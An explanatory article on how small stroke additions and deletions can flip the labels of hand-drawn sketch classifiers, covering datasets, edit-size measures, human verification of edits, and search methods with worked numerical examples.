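# Adversarial brittleness of hand-drawn sketch recognition under small stroke edits

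## Sketches, strokes and the networks that classify them

Sketch recognition is the task of assigning a hand-drawn picture to a category such as cat, table or pigeon. Neural networks do it well when the drawings resemble their training data, but adding or deleting one line sometimes changes the predicted category, even where people would give both versions the same name.

In *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections*, Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh (2018) trained a network to decide whether a drawing faithfully reproduces one standard picture of a cat. This task was narrower than recognising cats in general, because the drawings the network learned to reject were also of cats, made by members of the public. The researchers then took variants of the standard picture, deleted line segments at random so that the network rejected them, and searched for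 lines to add that would make it accept them. For some drawings, a single straight line was enough.

### Pen movements and pixels

A drawing made on a tablet or phone starts out as a record of what the pen did. Google Research's *Teaching Machines to Draw* describes this record as a series of actions: which way to move, when to lift the pen and when to stop. Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, write each recorded point as five numbers:

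(x, y, q₁, q₂, q₃)

Here x and y give the position on the canvas, and the other three numbers give the state of the pen. Exactly one of these three equals 1: the first when the pen touches the surface, the second when it lifts, and the third when the drawing ends. A drawing with T points is therefore a table of T rows and five columns, with the rows in drawing order, and is called a vector sketch. A stroke is the line drawn between putting the pen down and lifting it, so a straight whisker needs only two points, say (180, 120, 1, 0, 0) and (230, 112, 1, 0, 0), before the row that records the lift.

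A common variant, used in *SketchEmbedNet* (Wang, Ren and Zemel, 2021), replaces each position with its horizontal and vertical offset from the previous point. Moving one point in the middle of a line changes one row of positions but two rows of offsets. Changing only one row of offsets shifts everything drawn afterwards. Wang and colleagues also use "stroke" to mean a single pen movement, so changing one stroke in their sense can be a much smaller edit than changing a whole line.

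Most sketch applications work on images, so software has to draw the record onto a grid of pixels. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' procedure starts with a blank canvas and goes through the points in order. It draws a straight line between two successive points only if both have the pen down, using Bresenham's line algorithm, a standard graphics routine, to choose which pixels to switch on. The resulting raster sketch keeps the visible marks but loses the order and direction in which the person made them. Where lines touch or overlap, it also loses the number of strokes.

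Rasterising also makes it harder to search for stroke edits using gradients. A gradient measures how much a network's output would change for a tiny change in each of its inputs, so a researcher can use it to choose the direction of an edit. For a raster sketch, the researcher can compute the gradient for every pixel, but choosing where to move a point of the pen also requires knowing how the pixels change as that point moves. Bresenham's algorithm provides no usable derivative for this. If the point moves by a hundredth of a pixel, usually the same pixels stay on and the derivative is zero. If it moves slightly further, some pixel switches from off to on in one jump, where the derivative doesn't exist. The researcher therefore can't calculate how the score depends on the stroke without swapping in a rasteriser that draws lines with soft edges or treating the picture as a sum of separate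 stroke images.

### TU-Berlin and Quick, Draw!

Two public collections dominate the experiments. Eitz, Hays and Alexa built the older one, TU-Berlin, by asking people to draw named objects (*How Do Humans Sketch Objects?*, 2012). It contains 20,000 sketches, 80 in each of 250 categories. According to *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* (2023), 1,350 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk made the drawings, with a limit on how many each could contribute to a category. The files store the strokes in the order they were drawn, each as a Bézier spline, a smooth curve defined by a few control points, so researchers can use the same sketch in vector or raster form.

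The Quick, Draw! dataset comes from an online Google game in which players have 20 seconds to draw a given category while a neural network guesses, and they win if the network names it in time. The full public dataset holds about 50 million drawings in 345 categories, though many projects train on less. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 70,000 drawings per category, or about 24 million. Players have no reason to finish a picture once they have won, and the winning drawings are those that a network could recognise early. TU-Berlin participants, by contrast, had up to 30 minutes for each sketch. *Sketch-R2CNN* (2018), which tests a classifier on both collections, describes the TU-Berlin drawings as more realistic and the Quick, Draw! ones as more iconic and abstract. This difference matters for stroke edits because one line in a fast drawing with few lines may provide much of what identifies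 the object, and deleting it is a larger change than deleting one line from a detailed picture.

People do not recognise these sketches perfectly either. In the perceptual study in *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?*, they identified the category of a TU-Berlin sketch correctly 73% of the time, far above the 0.4% expected from random guessing among 250 categories.

Much of the error comes from the list of categories. *Deep Embedding using Bayesian Risk Minimization with Application to Sketch Recognition* (2018) lists pairs that are hard to tell apart in a line drawing, such as table and bench, monitor and TV, and panda and teddy bear. The bird categories in TU-Berlin are worse because they overlap. Seagull, pigeon, flying bird and standing bird are separate categories, but a drawing of a pigeon on the ground fits two of them. *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015) reports human accuracy of 24.8%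 on these four. Someone who answers "standing bird" for a sketch labelled pigeon is marked wrong despite recognising the object. Schneider and Tuytelaars selected 160 categories that people recognise without ambiguity, and some later work reports results on that subset as well as the full set.

An experiment on edits therefore needs human answers for both the original drawing and the altered one. If an experimenter adds a line to a drawing of a panda and people then say "teddy bear", they may have said the same about the original.

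### What each kind of classifier takes as input

Convolutional networks and vision transformers take the raster sketch as input. A convolutional network passes small filters over the pixel grid and combines local patterns into larger ones, while a vision transformer cuts the grid into square patches and relates each patch to the others. Neither receives any information beyond the pixels, so redrawing the outline of a cat's head anticlockwise instead of clockwise, or going over a line a second time, cannot change the classifier's answer if the pixels stay the same.

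Resolution also limits which edits a network can detect. Wang and colleagues rasterised Quick, Draw! at 28 by 28 pixels for a network that learns to copy drawings. *InkFM* (2025), which handles whole pages of handwritten notes as well as sketches, uses images at a resolution of 448 pixels. A gap of eight pixels between two lines at the higher resolution shrinks to half a pixel at the lower one, where the lines may merge. An edit that opens or closes that gap could affect InkFM's output but be absent from the input of the 28-pixel network.

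Recurrent networks and sequence transformers take the rows of pen points as input. A recurrent network processes the rows one at a time and updates an internal summary, whereas a transformer relates all the rows to one another at once. The redrawn cat's head is a new input to either network, because the rows have changed even though the picture has not. Wang and colleagues note that many different stroke sequences can produce the same drawing. Each raster sketch therefore corresponds to many vector sketches that look identical but that a sequence classifier may label differently.

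Conversely, a tiny change to the table, such as switching one pen state from lifted to touching, can draw a line right across the canvas. Researchers usually shorten the sequences with the Ramer-Douglas-Peucker algorithm, which drops points that lie close to the straight line between the points it keeps. A slight wobble in a line can therefore vanish before the classifier runs. *Sketch-R2CNN* gives the longest sequences after this step as 448 points for TU-Berlin and 321 for Quick, Draw!.

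Graph networks take a set of nodes and the links between them as input, and designs differ in what a node represents. *SSR-GNNs* (Cheng, Ren and Yang, 2022) compares two designs. In the baseline, a graph transformer, each node is a point on a stroke, with its coordinates. In the paper's own network, which was designed for robustness, each node is a whole stroke, and a link joins two strokes where the end of one meets the start of the other. Each node holds the distances between every pair of sample points on its stroke (ten points in the Quick, Draw! experiments), and each link holds the distances from the points of one stroke to those of the other. Sliding or turning the whole drawing does not change these distances, so by design neither edit can affect the network's classification, though both can affect that of a coordinate-based classifier.

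Their software recovers the strokes from the image by thinning the lines and cutting them at forks. It therefore doesn't use the order in which the person drew, and it may split a line that crosses itself into several strokes. It also deletes any stroke shorter than 5 pixels, so adding a dot or tick below that length would change the picture but not this classifier's input.

### Accuracy on unedited sketches

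An edit can cause an error only on a sketch the network originally classified correctly, so accuracy on unedited drawings limits how many sketches an experiment can use. *InkFM* gives a recent comparison of models on Quick, Draw!. The InkFM model is PaLIGemma, a three-billion-parameter model that takes an image and a text prompt, further trained on a mixture of handwriting tasks that included 450,000 Quick, Draw! drawings. It answers the question "What is drawn in this sketch?" The comparison also includes ResNet50, a standard convolutional network; Sketch-BERT, a pre-trained model from 2020 that represents a sketch as a sequence; and a small transformer trained from scratch on pen points.

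| Model | Input | Accuracy on Quick, Draw! |
|---|---|---|
| InkFM, after further training on the dataset | Image and question | 91.00% |
| Sketch-BERT, fine-tuned | Pen sequence | 88.30% |
| InkFM, before further training | Image and question | 86.58% |
| ResNet50 | Image | 86.03% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | Pen points | 85.55% |

The best of these models still mislabels about 9% of drawings. ResNet50 and the small transformer differ by less than half a percentage point, although ResNet50 receives no information about pen order and the transformer depends on it. Two classifiers can therefore have similar accuracy on ordinary drawings but be vulnerable to quite different edits.

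*SEA* (2026) proposes a score for how efficiently a sketch abstracts its object. It measures recognisability as the probability that a recogniser gives to the true category. The mean was 0.29 on Quick, Draw!, 0.62 on TU-Berlin and 0.86 on CommonSketch, the dataset that the comparison was meant to validate. On Quick, Draw! the most common value was only 0.02, and *SEA* notes that many of the drawings are incomplete. These numbers do not contradict InkFM's 91%, because a mean probability is not the share of correct answers, and both depend on the recogniser as well as the drawings. InkFM reached its figure after extra training on Quick, Draw! itself.

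On TU-Berlin, the most common value was 0.96 and the standard deviation was 0.41, which is close to the largest possible for a mean of 0.62. This suggests that the recogniser is nearly certain of many sketches and very unsure of many others, with fewer in between. A small edit is most likely to change the label on the sketches in between.

The evidence is thinner for general multimodal models, which handle images and text across many tasks. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) report that large vision-language models struggle to understand hand-drawn sketches, which they attribute mainly to the lack of a large dataset combining sketches, photographs and instructions. They built such a dataset and trained a model on it that did substantially better than existing ones. They tested locating objects, counting them, retrieving images and answering questions. None of these tasks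 involves choosing one category out of 345, so the results cannot be compared with the percentages in the table. The results also date from late 2025 and do not cover the stronger general models that followed in 2026.

Earlier accuracies are mainly of historical interest. In 2012, before deep networks were used on TU-Berlin, Eitz and colleagues' own classifier reached 56% on the dataset. Sketch-a-Net, a convolutional network built for sketches, reached 74.9% in 2015, against 73.1% for people, and its paper described this as the first time a machine had surpassed human performance on the task. The network probably owes part of that lead to having learned the labels from its training sketches. On the four bird categories, it scored 42.5%, against 24.8% for people. In 2023, *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception* cited 77.69% as a competitive accuracy.

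Cheng and colleagues' 2022 comparison is much smaller, with seven shape categories from Quick, Draw! and 1,000 training drawings in each. A convolutional network scored 87.14%, the graph transformer 80.71%, a recurrent network 75.43% and their own stroke graph 73.00%. With so few drawings and categories, the ranking is weak evidence of how these families would compare on the full dataset, but it does show that the stroke graph's insensitivity to position came with some loss of accuracy.

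### Adversarial examples, margins and access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues use a strict definition, in which users cannot distinguish the altered input from the original. This definition suits photographs because they have some colour or shade at every pixel, and an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice.

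A sketch offers much less room for this. Most of its pixels are blank, as Bandyopadhyay and colleagues stress when they argue for explaining a classifier's decision by strokes rather than pixels. An attacker could still spread a faint grey pattern over a raster sketch, and a convolutional network might respond to it, but a pen can't make such a pattern and the vector format can't store it. If the result is to remain a line drawing, every visible change must be a change to a line. A line 40 pixels long and one pixel wide covers less than 0.1% of a 224 by 224 pixel canvas, but it is black on white, so anyone who compares the original and edited drawings will probably find it.

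For this reason, the test for an adversarial stroke edit has to be whether people still assign the drawing to its original category while the classifier moves from the right label to a wrong one, even if the edit is noticeable. The cat drawings do not meet this condition, because the network went from rejecting them to accepting them, and Zhang and colleagues measured only the network's output, not how people classified the drawings. Their added lines are counterfactual edits, meant to advise a user on what to change. Zhang and colleagues regarded adversarial inputs as defects of the network and suggested excluding them by having the user set a minimum size for a correction. Yet their search begins with a modified technique for generating adversarial examples. The same procedure can produce both kinds of edit, and people have to judge the drawings to tell them apart.

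To follow an edit before the label changes, experimenters can use the margin. If s_k(x) is the score that a classifier gives to category k for drawing x, and c is the original category, the margin is

m(x) = s_c(x) − max s_k(x), taken over all k other than c.

Suppose a classifier scores a drawing 4.1 for cat and 3.6 for dog, its next highest score. The margin is the difference, 0.5. If deleting one stroke changes the scores to 3.7 and 3.5, the label is still cat, but the margin has dropped to 0.2, so the stroke evidently mattered. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. Margins computed from raw scores and from the corresponding probabilities always have the same sign but can differ in size, so margins from different studies are comparable only if both use the same kind of score. A probability above one half for the true category guarantees a positive margin, but a lower one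 doesn't determine the sign, because the remainder may be spread over many other categories.

How an experimenter searches for an edit depends on their access to the classifier. With white-box access, they have the network's weights and can compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues used gradients and the pattern of active units inside the network. Their network took up to 128 line segments as input, each represented by the four coordinates of its end points, so they could compute gradients for the coordinates directly. For a classifier of raster sketches, white-box access gives gradients only for the pixels unless the experimenter replaces the rasteriser with a differentiable one.

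With black-box access, the experimenter can only submit drawings and see the output, which may be a full set of scores or just the winning label. With scores, the experimenter can track the margin from one trial to the next, while a bare label shows only whether the edit succeeded. In either case, the experimenter can test an edit without a gradient by deleting a stroke from the vector sketch, rasterising the rest and submitting the result, which takes one query per edit.

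## Deciding which edits count as small and whether people still see the same object

Before testing a classifier on edited drawings, an experimenter has to decide which edits to allow, how to measure their size, and how to check whether people still see the same object. These choices can change the results even when the classifier and the original drawings stay the same.

### The cheapest edit that changes the label

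Let x be a drawing that the classifier f labels correctly, and let e(x) be the same drawing after an edit e. Among the edits allowed, the experimenter wants the one that

minimises cost(e), subject to f(e(x)) ≠ f(x).

The constraint means that the margin of the edited drawing has to fall below zero. A solution is a minimum-cost edit.

*Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions* (Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi, 2019) applies a version of this problem to sketches, though it mainly concerns people who were refused a loan by a model and want the easiest way to reverse the decision. Each action has a cost and a precondition that determines when it is possible, and the total cost is the sum over all the actions. For drawings from Quick, Draw!, the only action allowed was adding a straight line, and its cost was its length. The precondition required each line's length to be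 between 0.1 and 0.6 of the image's width, so that people could see it.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues took 16 drawings of cats that a network had failed to recognise and allowed up to six added lines. The search found a solution for 11 of them. One solution was a single line that looked like an extra whisker, while two others, with four and six lines, looked more arbitrary. They note that their penalty depends only on the length of the lines, and that they see no obvious way to write one that favours realistic strokes. Six ticks of length 0.1 scattered over a cat's face therefore receive the same penalty as one slash of length 0.6.

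The 11 solutions are also not necessarily the smallest possible edits. The researchers relaxed some of the problem's constraints to make it tractable, which removes any guarantee of finding the minimum. The size of each solution is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest edit. The result is weaker still for the five unsolved drawings, which may need more than six lines or may have solutions that the search missed.

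### How the choice of cost changes the ranking

Suppose an experimenter finds four edits that each change a classifier's answer for one drawing of a cat. Each line is one pixel wide, and its length is the number of pixels along it. The count of pen points includes the row that records each pen lift. The numbers are invented.

| Edit | Strokes changed | Length of line added or removed | Pen points changed | Pixels changed |
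|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the outline of the body | 1 | 300 | 13 | 300 |
| Add three short whiskers | 3 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Slide the tail three pixels sideways | 1 | 0 | 11 | 160 |
| Keep the pen down between the ear and the tail | 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 |

The whiskers are the largest edit by number of strokes, with the other three tied, but the smallest by pixels changed. Sliding the tail counts as zero if size is the length of line added or removed. Joining the ear to the tail is the smallest edit by pen points because it changes a single pen state. A limit of one stroke would rule out only the whiskers, while one of 100 pixels would allow only the whiskers.

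Counting strokes is easy to explain and matches what a person does with a pen, but it counts a dot the same as the outline of a body. It also depends on drawing habits, since one person draws a head as a single loop and another as four arcs. Measuring length avoids both problems but misses movement, unless the experimenter treats a move as erasing the old line and drawing a new one, in which case sliding the tail would count as 160.

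The number of pen points an edit changes depends on the file format. A long straight line counts as a small edit because it needs only two points. If the file stores offsets between points instead of positions, sliding the tail changes only two rows, the jump to its first point and the jump to the next stroke. The number of pixels changed depends on the resolution and pen width, but this measure works for any raster image, including photographs and handwritten digits.

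None of these measures of edit size suits every purpose, so it makes sense to search for edits using one and report the others for each edit found. It also helps to report the size as a share of the drawing, since one stroke makes up more of a sparse sketch than of a detailed one.

### Minimum-cost, irreducible and targeted edits

Many searches stop at an irreducible edit, one that no longer works if the experimenter undoes any single part of it, even though a smaller edit may exist. Suppose that deleting an ear and a whisker together changes the label, but deleting either alone doesn't. That edit is irreducible, but if deleting the tail alone also changes the label, then the tail is the smallest edit, at one stroke instead of two.

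Testing whether an edit is irreducible takes one query for each part of the edit. Proving that it is the smallest possible edit takes far more, because every smaller edit has to be ruled out. For example, a drawing with 20 strokes has 1,350 possible deletions of one, two or three strokes, and all of them must fail for a four-stroke deletion to be the minimum. There are more than a million possible deletions of any size.

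An irreducible edit can even contain a smaller edit that also changes the label. Suppose that deleting an ear, a whisker and the tail changes the label, and that putting back any one of them restores it. Deleting the tail alone might still change the label, because the classifier's score for cat doesn't necessarily fall with each deleted stroke. Undoing the parts one at a time would miss this because it tests only pairs of deletions.

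The experimenter also has to decide whether it matters which wrong category the classifier gives. The constraint f(e(x)) ≠ f(x) is untargeted, so any wrong category satisfies it. For a targeted change, the experimenter names a category t in advance and requires f(e(x)) = t. Ramakrishnan and colleagues targeted "cat", but their network had only two possible labels, so any change of label had to be to "cat". A classifier trained on all of Quick, Draw! has 344 possible wrong categories for each drawing.

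An untargeted edit, which can produce any wrong label, never has to be larger than the smallest targeted edit. It will often lead the classifier to choose a similar category, such as bench for a drawing of a table, and people may also hesitate between those two names. Getting the classifier to label a table as a giraffe will usually take a larger edit, but success is more revealing because few people are likely to have changed their answer too.

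### When people change their answer too

One short stroke across the top turns a 1 into a 7. The edit is tiny by any of the measures in the table, but a classifier is right to change its answer. A stroke can also change the category of a drawn object if it adds the one part that distinguishes two categories.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this problem on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In one of their examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. They describe human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns the category people would give an image, or a "garbage" class if people would give it none. For each image, they then define the size of the smallest change that makes the oracle return a different category.

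A stroke edit smaller than the smallest one that makes people see a different category can't have switched the category they see, though they may no longer recognise anything. A larger edit may or may not have switched it. This threshold is hard to apply because it differs from one drawing to the next and nobody can determine it from the strokes.

Tramèr and colleagues show why a better formula for the size of an edit would not remove the need to ask people whether they still see the same object. Suppose a distance measure always placed two drawings that people put in the same category closer together than two that they put in different categories. Anyone could then classify a new drawing correctly by comparing it with one known example from each category and choosing the nearest. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as building a classifier that never disagrees with people. The argument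 concerns a perfect measure, so a rough one can still be useful for discarding the most drastic edits before anyone looks at them.

### Adversarial and counterfactual edits

Researchers disagree about whether searching for adversarial examples and searching for counterfactuals are different tasks. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that they are formally equivalent, since both involve finding the closest input that the network puts in another class. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

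Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that one optimisation can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples but argues that they are different kinds of object. A digit classifier that is always right would have no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified, but it would still have counterfactuals, because altering a 3 until it becomes a 9 would change its answer. Freiesleben adds, as a lesser difference, that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to be useful.

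Freiesleben's distinction is more useful for stroke edits because it makes the true label part of the definition. The equivalence results concern how to find an edit, not whether the classifier's response to it was an error.

Suppose an edit changes a classifier's answer from panda to teddy bear. The edit is adversarial, and evidence of brittleness, only if people still say panda, because the classifier has then made an error that they don't make. If people now say teddy bear too, the classifier agrees with them, and the edit is a counterfactual that shows where the boundary between the two categories lies for both. If people split between the two names, there is no agreed label for judging the classifier's answer.

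People may occasionally agree on a third category, such as koala. The classifier is then wrong, but the edit has also changed what people see, so it belongs in a separate count. A search for edits that change the classifier's label misses the opposite failure, in which people change their answer but the classifier doesn't.

### Checking the edits with people

Tramèr and colleagues' study of digits is a useful starting point for a human check. They asked 40 evaluators to classify 100 digits each, 50 unedited and 50 chosen at random from the edited ones. They counted an edit as changing a digit's category if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on the new category.

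All the evaluators gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unedited digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Confusion about an edited digit therefore almost certainly came from the edit. For the 100 digits that an automatic method altered by changing as few pixels as possible, the paper reports that people agreed on a new category for 55, agreed on the original for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. These counts add up to 107, so at least one is wrong. If the first two are correct, the third should be 11.

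Sketches need more preparation than digits. People identify only 73% of TU-Berlin drawings correctly, so many unedited sketches would miss a 70% threshold. The experimenter should ask people to name the unedited drawings and keep only those that pass, preferably before running the search.

The check also needs control drawings with random edits of the same size as those the search found. If the search deleted one stroke 40 pixels long, the control is the original drawing with a different stroke of about that length deleted. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a study of photographs, used a version of this control. The researchers turned each adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the pattern's size and other statistics but removed most of its effect on the networks. When people saw the photographs briefly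 and had to choose between the true category and the adversarial one, they chose the adversarial one more often with the original pattern than with the flipped one.

An added stroke can be mirrored in the same way, from one side of the canvas to the other. But in a symmetrical drawing, the mirrored stroke may land somewhere meaningful, such as a cat's opposite cheek, so using several random positions is safer than using one reflection.

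No viewer should see two versions of the same drawing, since someone who has just named the original is likely to recognise it despite the extra line. The experimenter can divide the viewers into three groups and rotate the unedited, searched and random versions among them, so that each person sees every drawing once and every drawing appears in all three forms. Viewers should not know which drawings have been edited or how the classifier labelled them.

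The wording of the question can decide the result. In the first experiment of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people looked at 48 meaningless patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects such as a bagel. For each pattern, they saw the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern, and guessed which one the network had given. Across eight experiments of this general kind, the researchers found that people could anticipate the network's answers. But people might not have called the pattern a bagel if asked what it was. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design.

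Free naming is the better main test for stroke edits because it doesn't suggest an answer. But someone has to decide which names are equivalent, for example whether "kitten" counts as cat, and should do so before seeing the results. A forced choice between the original category and the classifier's new one is more sensitive to slight shifts in what people see, but it makes them pick one even when the drawing looks like neither. Adding a "neither" option reduces that problem. If the experimenter uses both tests, free naming should come first.

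Researchers also have to fix the threshold for agreement before they see the responses. If 65% of viewers say panda, the category counts as preserved under a 60% threshold but split under a 70% one, so setting the threshold afterwards would let researchers choose the result. With few viewers, a drawing can also reach the threshold by luck. If 60% of all people would call an edited drawing a panda, it has about a 38% chance of reaching the 70% threshold with ten viewers and about a 13% chance with 40.

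### What existing human labels can contribute

Collecting this many judgements takes time and money, so it makes sense to look for existing ones. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) asked people to draw 128 kinds of object, with a limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per sketch, and kept 89,797 sketches along with their pen coordinates. They also asked 1,709 people to name sketches from a set of 8,192, and collected at least 12 judgements for each sketch. Viewers could enter up to five guesses per sketch from a list of 1,854 names. Some viewers had also drawn for the study, but none saw their own sketches.

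The intended name made up 3.1% of the answers for four-second drawings and 19.9% for 32-second ones. These shares can't be compared with the 73% on TU-Berlin, because the answers include people's extra guesses and the list of names is much longer. The wrong answers tended to be related in meaning to the right one. On a scale where 0.5 means no such tendency, the score rose from 0.63 at four seconds to 0.79 at 32.

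These answers show which categories people already confuse, which names they use interchangeably, and how long they take to make a reasonably clear drawing. Someone planning an edit experiment can use the answers to avoid objects that people rarely name correctly, and can edit the same sketches using the pen coordinates.

The published figures pool the answers for all 16 sketches of an object at each time limit, but an edit experiment requires the answers for individual drawings. Twelve judgements of one drawing give only a rough estimate of how many people would recognise it. If nine of 12 people name a sketch correctly, the 95% interval for the share in the wider population runs from about 47% to 91%. Comparing four-second drawings with 32-second ones doesn't show the effect of an edit either, because different people made them and the quick drawings are not slow ones with strokes removed.

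Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether vision models respond to sketches as people do, which matters for whether a model could replace human viewers. Of the 17 models they compared, even the best agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but an experimenter would have to show this on edited sketches before relying on a model.

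CommonSketch, the dataset published with *SEA*, lists the visible parts that people usually draw for each of its 300 categories. The list for zebra includes head, ears, eyes, mouth, stripes and nostrils. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, drafted the lists, and people reviewed them. Annotators then marked each part as present or absent in each of 23,100 sketches.

With such a list, an experimenter can describe what an edit did before asking anyone to name the result. Deleting all of a zebra's stripes removes an expected part, and people may well start to call the drawing a horse. A new label from the classifier would be more suspicious if the edit deleted only one stripe of 12, because the list of parts would be unchanged. The list doesn't record how the parts are arranged, so it would also be unchanged if a cat's ears were moved below its chin.

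The dataset is a poor source of drawings for stroke edits because its files are images that don't record the pen strokes. The researchers also discarded any sketch whose GPT-4o caption did not contain the category name. That filter probably removed many of the borderline drawings that are most likely to change label.

The models that *SEA* compares do not yet detect parts reliably enough to follow a small edit. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 85.5% of parts, and the open models scored between 52.6% and 81.2%. Animals have 12.3 listed parts on average, so 85.5% accuracy would mean nearly two mistakes per drawing, when the edit may have changed only one part. The comparison does not include the stronger models released since GPT-4o.

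The *SEA* score is even less suitable as a substitute for viewers. It rises when a recognition model gives a high probability to the right category and the drawing contains few of the listed parts. An edit that causes the model to misclassify a drawing therefore lowers the score, even if people see no difference. The score does agree with human judgement, but the two studies that compared them did not test whether an edited drawing still belonged to its original category. In one, 27 people agreed with about 88% of the score's rankings of sets of three sketches. In the other, 37 people rated 88 images for how well they balanced simplicity and recognisability.

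### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, a classifier correctly labels 1,000 sketches that people also name reliably. A search finds single-stroke additions or deletions that change the classifier's label for 200 of them. Viewers then name the 200 edited sketches. They give the original category for 150 and the classifier's new label for 30, and they disagree about the other 20.

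The raw flip rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The label-preserving rate is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%, and this is the measure of brittleness. With p as the rate and n as the number of sketches, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.15 ± 0.022,

or about 12.8% to 17.2%.

The two rates can rank classifiers differently. If the same search flipped 180 sketches on another classifier and people still put 170 of them in the original category, that classifier would have the lower raw rate (18%) but the higher label-preserving rate (17%).

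The interval covers only the random variation from which 1,000 sketches were sampled. It doesn't cover viewers' errors or edits that the search missed. Missed edits are a particular concern for the 30 sketches that people assigned to the new category, because the search stops at the first flip, and a different edit might have fooled the classifier but not people. The experimenter could resume the search on those 30 sketches and on the 20 that split the viewers. If all 50 also had a label-preserving edit, the rate would be 20%.

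Even an exact figure of 15% would not show whether the classifier has a specific weakness or is simply unsteady, because a search tries many edits and keeps the one that works. Suppose a random one-stroke edit has a 1% chance of changing a sketch's label. If the outcomes were independent, 20 random tries per sketch would change the label at least once for about 18% of sketches. This is close to the raw rate in the example, so repeated tries alone might explain the search's success.

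Comparing the searched edits with random edits of the same size can distinguish these explanations. Making one random edit per sketch measures ordinary sensitivity to noise, the chance that a stray mark or a forgotten line changes the answer. Trying as many random edits as the search tries shows how much of the search's success came from repetition. The sizes have to match because the searched edits might otherwise succeed only by being larger.

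If one random edit flips 12% of the sketches while people still see the original category, ordinary users will run into the problem without an attacker. If one random edit flips 1%, the best of 20 flips 6%, and the search flips 15%, the classifier handles most stray marks but has weak points that the search can find, and an attacker needs only one of them.

In the example, viewers kept the original category for 75% of the edits that changed the classifier's label. If they kept it for 95% of random edits to the same 200 sketches, the search tended to pick strokes that people also rely on.

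## Finding strokes whose removal changes the label

Deletions are the easiest stroke edits to search for because the only candidates are the sketch's n existing strokes, whereas an added line can start, bend and end anywhere on the canvas. The main difficulty is choosing which combinations of strokes to try deleting.

### Four search methods and their cost

The method that requires the least computation deletes each stroke in turn and puts it back before trying the next. If deleting any single stroke changes the label, this method finds that stroke, and no edit can change fewer strokes.

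If no single deletion changes the label, a greedy search can delete several strokes. It removes the stroke whose deletion lowers the margin most, tests all the remaining strokes again, and repeats until the label changes. This requires the classifier's scores, not just its label.

A greedy search never restores a stroke it has removed, so it often deletes more than necessary. Backward pruning puts the deleted strokes back one at a time, keeping each one in the sketch if the label is still wrong. The deletion is irreducible when restoring any one of the remaining deleted strokes would correct the label.

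Exhaustive search tries every combination of strokes in order of increasing cost, and is the only one of the four methods that always finds a minimum-cost edit if one exists. The table gives the number of classifier calls, excluding the one for the unedited drawing.

| Method | Calls for n strokes | Calls for 20 strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Each stroke alone | n | 20 |
| Greedy removal of k strokes | kn − k(k − 1)/2 | 57 for k = 3 |
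| Pruning a deletion of k strokes | at most k(k + 1)/2 | at most 6 for k = 3 |
| Every combination | at most 2ⁿ − 1 | at most 1,048,575 |

Testing every combination of strokes to remove, at 1,000 drawings a second, takes about 17 minutes for a sketch with 20 strokes and about 12 days for one with 30.

### A worked example

In this made-up example, a sketch has a fixed outline and four removable strokes, A, B, C and D, with lengths of 10, 20, 8 and 4. The classifier labels the full sketch correctly with a margin of 2.0.

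| Strokes removed | Length removed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 |
| B | 20 | 1.6 |
| C | 8 | 1.5 |
| D | 4 | 1.8 |
| A, B | 30 | 0.5 |
| A, C | 18 | 0.4 |
| A, D | 14 | 0.6 |
| B, C | 28 | −0.2 |
| B, D | 24 | 1.3 |
| C, D | 12 | 1.2 |
| A, B, C | 38 | −0.9 |
| A, B, D | 34 | 0.1 |
| A, C, D | 22 | −0.1 |
| B, C, D | 32 | −0.5 |

The table omits the removal of all four strokes, which can't be the cheapest edit because removing B and C is already enough.

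No single deletion changes the label. Greedy search first removes A, which lowers the margin most, to 0.9. With A gone, removing C lowers the margin to 0.4, further than removing B or D would. Removing B then lowers it to −0.9 and changes the label. The search has used nine calls and deleted three strokes with a total length of 38.

Pruning puts A back, and the margin rises only to −0.2, so the label is still wrong. Putting back either B or C as well would restore the right label, so deleting B and C is an irreducible deletion of two strokes, with a total length of 28. The greedy search had already tested every drawing involved in pruning except the one without B and C, so an experimenter who kept the earlier results needs only one more call.

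Deleting B alone lowers the margin by only 0.4 and deleting C alone by only 0.5, but deleting both lowers it by 2.2. The two strokes are largely redundant because either one is enough to keep the label, as the handle or spout might be in a drawing of a teapot. Ranking the strokes by their separate effects and deleting the top two would remove A and C and leave a margin of 0.4. A low score for a single stroke therefore doesn't show that the classifier doesn't use it.

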